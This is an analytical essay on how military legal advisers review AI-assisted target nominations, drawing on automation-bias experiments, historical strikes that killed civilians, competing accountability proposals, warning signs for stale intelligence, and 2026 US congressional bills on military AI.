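Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces engaged about 5,000 targets within 96 hours in the early part of recent operations, an average of one every 69 seconds. Grok, a language model made by xAI, reportedly generated 2,000 of them. Ten minutes of legal review for each of the 5,000 targets would take 833 lawyer-hours, or nearly nine lawyers on duty at all times for four days. The Department of Defense reportedly hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour in future, which would require 167 lawyers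 on duty at any given time. Staff can review planned targets before a war, but this helps little if the force keeps generating new ones that quickly.

Software may also reduce the number of people who see a target before the lawyer does. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that about twenty people in a US Army corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 Iraq war. The officer who doubted the target in Belgrade had come across it by chance, which is less likely to happen with 99 percent fewer people.

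Lawyers can limit their checks to the nominations most likely to be wrong. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 nominations rest on old entries, and these include 80 of the 100 wrong descriptions. If lawyers spent ten minutes checking each of the 200 against a separate source, and the check caught 60 percent of errors, they would remove 48 wrong descriptions in about 33 hours. The same check on all 1,000 would take 167 hours and remove only 12 more. Lawyers can select nominations this way only if the system records how old each entry is.

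A large workload is also a weak legal excuse if the attacker created it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for failing to take precautions.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead someone to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it.

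People can die when operators accept an automated system's mistake or reject its correct output. In 2003, mistakes by the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

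The largest of the experiments described here had 9,000 participants, about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked them to decide whether pictures showed their own country's military aircraft or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten timed rounds in which part of the aircraft was hard to see or hidden. In most rounds the participant gave an answer, received advice that might be right or wrong, and could then change the answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that its testing and training were still under way.

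People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers on its advice. The predicted rate was 20 percent for participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. If this applies to lawyers, a short introduction to a targeting program could leave them more trusting than no training. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer was often right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to listen to any source that might know more.

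Labels and the difficulty of the round had smaller effects. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by about 1.7 percentage points, and the effect was nearly the same for human analysts. A general statement about testing made people slightly more willing to accept a claim about a particular aircraft. Harder rounds raised switching on the AI's advice by about 3.5 points. These rounds gave people less to see and, in some cases, less time, so the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure. Time pressure may also affect a lawyer with ten minutes per target differently from someone with seven seconds per picture.

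In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were at most 25 years old and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group.

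Those figures understate the bias, because the totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues separately analysed the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. In those rounds, the predicted error rate was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

The comparison suggests, but cannot prove, that military education helps. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI became far more familiar in between. Cadets were also much better at the task from the start, getting 77 percent right in practice against the public's 52 percent, though the adjustment should account for some of that difference. But the cadets did pay attention to how well tested the adviser was, switching in 8.5 percent of rounds when it had extensive testing and 4.6 percent when it did not. Whether the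 adviser was a person or a machine made little difference.

An Australian study by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found no effect from labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software. In the experiment, 81 trainee officers watched short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. They controlled a gunsight with a mouse and had to decide whether to shoot. Some of the films had labels, and some of those labels were wrong.

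Trainees' accuracy often depended heavily on what the stranger was carrying. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect, but with only 81 participants, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. The researchers had also warned participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them.

In both military experiments, the people who resisted bad advice could see the evidence for themselves. The cadets could compare a wing with a guide, and the trainees could see whether the stranger had a rifle. This supports the case for a separate source of facts, but it also limits how far the results apply to lawyers. A legal adviser reading the entry for the harbour building cannot see who works inside and, if given only the label, has nothing to compare it with.

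### Experiments and surveys that found distrust

One experiment suggests that people trust intelligence officers more than machines. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, ran it with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky's essay on the experiment does not give the number of participants or the size of the effect, and he stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations.

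This distrust may not protect legal review much, because lawyers usually receive a target from an analyst, even when software first proposed it. If people are more willing to approve a strike on a human officer's word, passing a machine's output through an analyst could make it more persuasive without making it more accurate. The effect of detail is also worrying, since a thick folder can reassure readers without containing anything that lets them check the claim.

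Surveys of American officers have also found caution. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports that service members generally questioned the merits of working with machines in an imagined war against a major power. He varied nine attributes of the technology, including how forces used it and with what oversight, to see which ones changed people's willingness to work with it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an October 2023 survey that used a similar method to ask officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about AI that helps with strategic decisions.

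These surveys measured what officers said they would trust, not whether they would notice a false identification. An officer could tell a researcher that AI needs close oversight and still approve the two hundredth target of the day without question. Some evidence suggests that attitudes and behaviour go together, since the West Point cadets were more sceptical than the public about AI's accuracy and also followed its wrong advice less often. But the cadets were doing ten rounds of an unfamiliar task, which is very different from working on a targeting staff for a month.

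Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected the AI's correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1 percent. These figures may overstate distrust, because the calculation seems to include rounds in which participants already had the right answer and kept it. The number of trials in the calculation is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The researchers warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

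### What the experiments mean for legal advisers

Automation bias among legal advisers is plausible but not established, though legal scholars often write as if deference to machines were a known fact. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort human oversight of targeting. Shereshevsky complains that claims about automation bias in this field frequently lack evidence. The experiments support his complaint, since people followed wrong advice in a minority of cases and sometimes preferred a human source. But none of the experiments reproduced the long hours, pressure from commanders and enormous target lists that worry the scholars.

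The experiments also leave out the type of automation bias that seems most relevant to legal review. Kahn and colleagues tested only errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice from a system. The danger at Minab, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old data, was an error of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. A lawyer who assumes that software has already removed the doubtful targets could make the same error.

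Experience with a good system may make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. An adviser who has seen 500 correct targets in a row has good reason to trust the next one, which makes an error harder to notice. The ten-round experiments were too short to create such trust.

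Much deference to target files may have nothing to do with machines. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an armed force's procedures make people trust software more than it deserves, the fault lies with the organisation, not individual bias. They think this is closer to what happened with Lavender, because its use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Similarly, a lawyer who accepts identifications by convention will accept a false one whether it comes from an analyst, a database or a program. Even a lawyer who distrusts AI may be satisfied when a program's answer matches the official record from which the program copied it.

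No published experiment appears to have given legal advisers machine-generated target files and measured whether they caught the false identifications. The participants in the experiments described here were members of the public, cadets, academics and officers. In the experiment closest to legal work, researchers told participants that the target was legitimate.

Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give military lawyers twenty invented target files, including four with false descriptions. They could vary at random whether a file named software or an analyst as its source, whether it showed the date of the newest evidence, and whether the lawyer could consult a separate source. Half the lawyers could have an afternoon for the task and the other half twenty minutes. The researchers would count how often lawyers questioned the false descriptions and how often they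 delayed files with sound ones. An armed forces law school already has the participants, and the files would not need to contain secrets.

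## Competing views on when an adviser should challenge the facts

Without experiments on legal advisers themselves, arguments about what they should do have to rely on principle and past cases. *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency* (Lubin, 2022) describes one of the most useful cases, an Israeli strike in November 2019 on what the military took to be an Islamic Jihad training complex in Deir al-Balah, Gaza. The strike killed a family of eight. The military had earlier listed the site as an "infrastructure target", but nobody had reviewed whether Islamic Jihad still used it or checked the area for civilians, although a family of herders had been living in its shacks for some time.

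This case resembles the harbour building example, but with real deaths. The law on training complexes was easy to apply, but the listing was out of date. There are four main views on who should have questioned the listing: the intelligence staff alone, the legal adviser, somebody independent of both, or an intelligence agency whose state must pay for the agency's careless mistakes.

### Lawyers should keep to the law

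One argument against having lawyers challenge the facts is that they usually lack access to the underlying intelligence. Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, does not hold this view but provides good evidence for it. He writes that commanders often do not know how to verify intelligence properly and do not see the raw material, which specialists have processed long before it arrives. A lawyer on the commander's staff is usually no better placed. If an adviser asks a few amateur questions and gets confident answers, everyone may trust the intelligence more even though it is no more reliable.

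The commander must also take responsibility for the decision. Most of the commanders Jones asked already thought the lawyer was responsible for the strike. If lawyers start to vouch for the facts too, commanders can more easily shift that responsibility to them.

Extra checks also take time. David Deptula, a retired general who ran air operations early in the Afghan war, says planners told him in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* he also recalls that restrictive rules made the United States pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Deptula was criticizing policy limits, not lawyers' questions, but any reviewer who delays a strike can cause the same kind of loss.

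According to an article in War on the Rocks, British doctrine has the legal adviser consider whether a force could strike in compliance with international law, and a policy adviser consider whether it should. Neither adviser considers whether the file identifies the building correctly. At Deir al-Balah, a lawyer who considered only the law would have given correct advice about training complexes without preventing the family's deaths.

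Someone who thinks lawyers should keep strictly to the law can reply that the intelligence staff failed, and that the remedy is better intelligence work. That is fair up to a point, but the pure version of this view is inconsistent. The duty to verify is itself law, so even a lawyer who keeps strictly to the law has to ask what checking took place.

### Lawyers should ask what the assessment rests on

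On this view, the adviser asks Voss's questions about sources, dates and alternatives, leaves the analysis to the analysts, and records the facts assumed in the legal opinion.

The bombing of the abbey at Monte Cassino in Italy shows how asking for the source can expose an error. In February 1944 Allied commanders suspected that German troops were inside. An intelligence officer who had intercepted a German conversation mistook the word "Abt", meaning abbot, for an abbreviation of a word for a military unit, and reported that a headquarters was in the abbey. A Colonel Hunt later asked to see the entire intercept, which turned out to mean that the abbot was in the monastery with his monks. By then it was too late to stop the attack, which killed 250 civilians sheltering there. No German troops were present. Anyone could have asked for the full text, even without the German needed to correct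 the translation.

An opinion that states its assumed facts might read like this for the harbour building:

> Attacking this building is lawful if the enemy navy is using it as a headquarters on the day of the attack. The newest evidence of that use is nine years old and comes from one database entry. Nobody has since looked for a civilian tenant. This opinion supports an attack only if the head of intelligence confirms the current use before launch.

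Commercial lawyers often write opinions in a similar way, listing the facts they assume. They are not supposed to rely on an assumption they know to be false. Listing the assumptions also protects the commander's ownership of the decision, because it shows which part of the answer came from the lawyer and which part someone else must still supply.

Assumptions stated in legal advice risk becoming boilerplate. A lawyer with two hundred target folders can paste "assuming the intelligence is accurate" into every one, which protects only the lawyer. To be useful, an assumption has to specify a particular fact, the date of the evidence, and who must confirm it. A commander can skim past a general disclaimer, but is more likely to want a fact checked if it is marked "last confirmed nine years ago".

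A lawyer can ask good questions and still miss an important fact by asking the wrong person. In March 2017, American aircraft bombed a mosque complex near al-Jinah in Syria, where the military believed al-Qaeda members were meeting, and killed 38 people. Some members of the intelligence team knew it was a religious complex, but that information reached neither the no-strike list nor the officer with authority to approve the attack. A lawyer who had asked other members of the team might not have learned about the mosque.

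### Somebody independent should check the facts

The people who write an assessment are poorly placed to find its flaws. In most cases, Lubin would prefer that a group of analysts challenge each of an agency's conclusions before the agency issues the assessment. A headquarters could also use a red team, which argues against a plan, or a civilian-harm specialist, who looks for the people and places that target analysts are not looking for. Any of them would have had a better chance than a lawyer of finding the herders at Deir al-Balah.

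An independent checker can still miss an error if it relies on the same source as the original assessment, as US European Command did with the Belgrade target. The checker needs to use a different source as well as report to a different superior.

Someone must also be required to resolve any disagreement that a second look may produce. Before the attack on Monte Cassino, the American air force general Ira Eaker flew over the abbey and thought he saw German uniforms on a clothesline. Major General Geoffrey Keyes flew over several times, saw no sign of Germans, and said of those who did, "They've been looking so long, they're seeing things." The Allies bombed the abbey even though they had this independent check.

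Specialist posts are also easy to cut, as the Pentagon showed with its civilian-harm teams before the Iran war. Supporters of independent checks can reasonably answer that Congress should make the checks compulsory. But no headquarters has enough spare analysts to reassess a thousand targets, so it would still have to choose which ones to send for review. A lawyer who reads every file could help it choose.

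### The intelligence agency should owe a duty of care

Lubin thinks all this focuses too much on the commander's headquarters. Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, but a reasonable commander relies on an intelligence agency, and the law of war barely regulates how that agency must work.

His example is a policy that President Obama adopted in 2013, which allowed certain drone strikes only with "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would die. It left the agencies to decide how to assess near certainty. In January 2015, after hundreds of hours of surveillance, an American drone strike on an al-Qaeda compound killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The United States had not known they were inside.

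Lubin proposes a "reasonable intelligence agency" test. Lawyers would read Article 57, the treaty rule on precautions, as covering a state's intelligence agencies as well as its commanders, and would spell out what it requires of them. If an agency fell below the standard and civilians died as a result, the state would have broken the law and would owe the victims compensation. Lubin focuses on the state's liability rather than that of individual analysts or commanders. He thinks the change could be made without a new treaty, for example through ICRC guidance and case-by-case court rulings.

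The standard would be higher for rich countries with good technology and for strikes planned weeks ahead. An assessor would judge whether an agency had met it by how carefully the agency verified and debated its information, and by whether it kept records and disclosed what it could. Lubin argues that neither aerial surveillance nor signals intelligence is currently good enough to justify an attack by itself. The law could at least presume that such a source alone is insufficient unless the state shows otherwise.

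Lubin's test would change the result in real cases. In July 2014, an Israeli strike on a Gaza beach killed four children aged 9 to 11. The military's investigators closed the case without charges, and a spokesman said the people involved could not have identified the figures as children from aerial surveillance. Under Lubin's test, that fact counts against the state, because a force should not rely on a camera alone if the camera cannot distinguish children from fighters.

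The proposal's weak point is enforcement. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a case about a drone strike in Yemen that killed a preacher opposed to al-Qaeda, because it considered targeting a matter for the president. The evidence is also usually secret. Lubin answers that a tribunal can hold secrecy against a state, as the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission did when Eritrea withheld information. But most victims have no tribunal that will hear their case.

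Commentators also disagree about how much of this duty is new. Lubin believes the law of war does not currently prohibit negligence in producing intelligence. He acknowledges that Human Rights Watch and a UN commission read the law more strictly after the al-Jinah strike. The UN mission that examined Minab this year also treated a failure to verify as a violation. If the stricter reading is right, Lubin's test mainly clarifies a duty that states already have.

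A rule about compensation comes too late to protect the people in a targeted building, and it doesn't tell a lawyer how to handle the intelligence file under review. It could still help the lawyer, because an agency that might have to explain its assessment to a tribunal has a reason to record the dates and sources that the lawyer needs to ask for.

### Warning signs on which all four views could agree

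Supporters of the four views disagree about who should check a target, but they could agree on when to check it. A useful warning sign is one that a person can see in the file without analysing intelligence. Even someone who wants lawyers to keep to legal questions can accept a rule that they return any file with such a sign to the analysts.

| Warning sign | A case that shows the risk | What would settle the doubt |
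|---|---|---|
| Nobody has recently confirmed how the enemy uses the site | The old listing at Deir al-Balah | New evidence of use, not just a new picture of the roof |
| The identification rests on one source, or on several that copy it | The surveillance of the Gaza beach | A different kind of source that agrees |
| The site normally serves civilians | The mosque complex at al-Jinah | Evidence of current military use, and an answer from people who know the site |
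| The file gives no confidence level | The undefined "near certainty" of 2013 | A stated level with the analyst's reasons |
| Nobody can explain a program's output | Maven's early trouble with tanks | An analyst who traces the output to its data and confirms it separately |

The case in the last row comes from Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to 30 percent. The program has presumably improved, but an adviser who sees only the word "tank" cannot know whether snow made the identification less reliable.

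The civilian-site warning, like the legal presumption for civilian objects, helps only if somebody suspects that the site is civilian. The age of the evidence therefore has to count as a warning sign by itself, even when the site has a military label. For a planned strike on a building in a town, a limit of a few weeks on the age of evidence of use would be defensible, but several years would be too long.

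Too many warnings would also be a problem, because staff will learn to clear them by habit if half the files on a list have one. At Minab, senior commanders reportedly approved targets despite warnings about old data. A warning only works as a safeguard if the target comes off the list until a named person has answered it.

### Raising a challenge and recording it

A workable procedure could start with the adviser questioning the analyst responsible for the target. If the analyst cannot answer, the adviser goes to the head of intelligence, who can ask for more collection or assign a second analyst. If the adviser and the head of intelligence still disagree, the adviser takes the question to the commander and tells the senior lawyer at the next headquarters up. The commander can order the attack anyway but has to write down why.

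The adviser should write the doubt down in one sentence, because spoken doubts can change as people pass them on. This seems to have happened with the telephone warning about the Belgrade target.

The record can be short, with just the question, the answer, the date of the newest evidence, and the name of the person who decided to continue. Lubin wants agencies to keep this kind of record throughout the intelligence process, because without it nobody can later judge whether a decision was reasonable.

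Some people will write less if they think an investigator may read what they write. Lubin's solution is to treat states more leniently when they document and disclose their mistakes. An armed force could apply the same principle to its own staff, so that an analyst who records a doubt is safer than one who keeps quiet.

### When time is short

Any sensible version of these rules demands fewer checks from troops under attack than from forces planning a strike in advance. Lubin gives the example of a platoon that takes unexpected fire from a nearby building and has to respond with the partial information it has. But he notes that forces typically plan air strikes days, weeks or even months ahead.

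According to the War on the Rocks article, a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. The figure is more worrying for targets that appear during the fighting than for fixed ones, which staff can review beforehand.

An adviser who has only a minute can ask what harm waiting would do. Houston Cantwell, a retired general, was flying an F-16 over Afghanistan in 2010 when a convoy in a town came under fire from four directions. He believed the law allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman held back because the fire was doing little damage and they were worried about the people nearby. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. Cantwell was a pilot rather than an adviser, and he had no doubt about who was shooting, but his case shows that there is sometimes time to wait even in an emergency.

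When waiting would lead to deaths, the adviser should give a conditional answer, such as "lawful if those are the men who fired", and say the condition aloud. Staff can write down the reasons afterwards.

Deptula thinks the civilian-harm tools that suited Afghanistan would be unworkable in a war with China. He expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, with the most important commanders deep underground, far from civilians. He is probably right about the bunkers, but he also expects attacks on infrastructure, and planners can identify much of that in peacetime and have years to check it.

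### Software that looks for old or conflicting data

A program can check for old data without any new source of intelligence. It compares the date of the evidence with a cutoff and flags the file if the evidence is older. Shared-source errors do little harm to this check as long as the program uses the date of the last real evidence, not the date when somebody last copied the entry.

Finding a conflict is harder because it takes a second source. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check searches an area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian buildings. Users choose the radius, the number of checks and the data to search, though the search always includes the global no-strike list.

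According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that list can be out of date. If the trade college was never added and the user enters no other data, the search will find nothing. That repeats the shared-source error and may make it worse, because the staff now have a result on the screen as evidence that they checked.

The tool could be much more useful with other data, and Palantir suggests adding phone locations, recent social media pictures and material from aid groups. Two hundred phones that arrive at the harbour building every morning and leave every afternoon might belong to sailors, but they would give an analyst a reason to look more closely. Hurried headquarters staff could still choose a small radius and one old list. The screen should therefore show which sources the program searched and how old they were, especially when it found nothing. The rechecking function that Palantir added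 to Maven after Minab raises the same question about sources.

The War on the Rocks article goes further and proposes using AI as a live red team that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Its author admits that questioning a machine's reasoning could use up the time the machine saves. A more basic problem is that a red-team program using the same target record could produce an excellent analysis of the consequences of bombing a naval headquarters and still fail to detect the college.

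### Proposals in the US Congress

In May and June 2026, American senators introduced several bills on military AI. As Just Security summarizes the bills, some provisions come close to requiring a check on targets.

| Bill and sponsors | Relevant requirement |
|---|---|
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Uncertain or anomalous outputs go to a person for additional review |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act (Schiff) | Operators assess whether outputs comply with American and international law, and testing includes a realistic civilian presence |
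| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | A system that uses force makes no more errors than trained human operators |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons and Reed) | The department sorts AI capabilities by how much human judgement they need to reduce risks to life |

Gillibrand's rule comes closest to a warning sign an adviser could use, but it might not have helped at Minab. The database entry listed the building as naval, and a program that relied on the entry would have had no basis for treating its output as uncertain. The rule would catch such a case only if the system counted old data as a source of uncertainty.

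The bills also leave unclear which software they would cover. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". These functions include much of what decision-support software does, but a lawyer could argue that a program that only lists targets is not a weapon system. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Clark, an analyst at the think tank Hudson, interprets the proposed controls as covering the decision-support systems used to plan strikes in Iran.

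The proposals that have advanced furthest are in the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and takes substantial parts from one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. It would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Pentagon already uses without clearly defining it. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

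The records would help an adviser, or a later investigator, find the nine-year-old entry behind a machine's recommendation. The near-miss reports might document some of the cancelled strikes missing from the public evidence. But a lawyer who stopped an attack because someone had made a wrong entry might have nothing to report, since the software would have worked as designed.

Just Security's main criticism is that the bills rely on human judgement without saying how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Someone who approves a final list without seeing the data behind it satisfies a rule about human involvement but checks very little.

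None of the provisions in the defence bill had become law by mid-November 2026. The House passed its own version, which included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote on 14 July to move towards debating the bill failed, 50 to 46. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text and called the bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over spending and Iran.

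Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, but the ideas may well return because Democrats won both chambers in November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Jack Reed, a sponsor of the bill that the committee largely followed, as next in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee.
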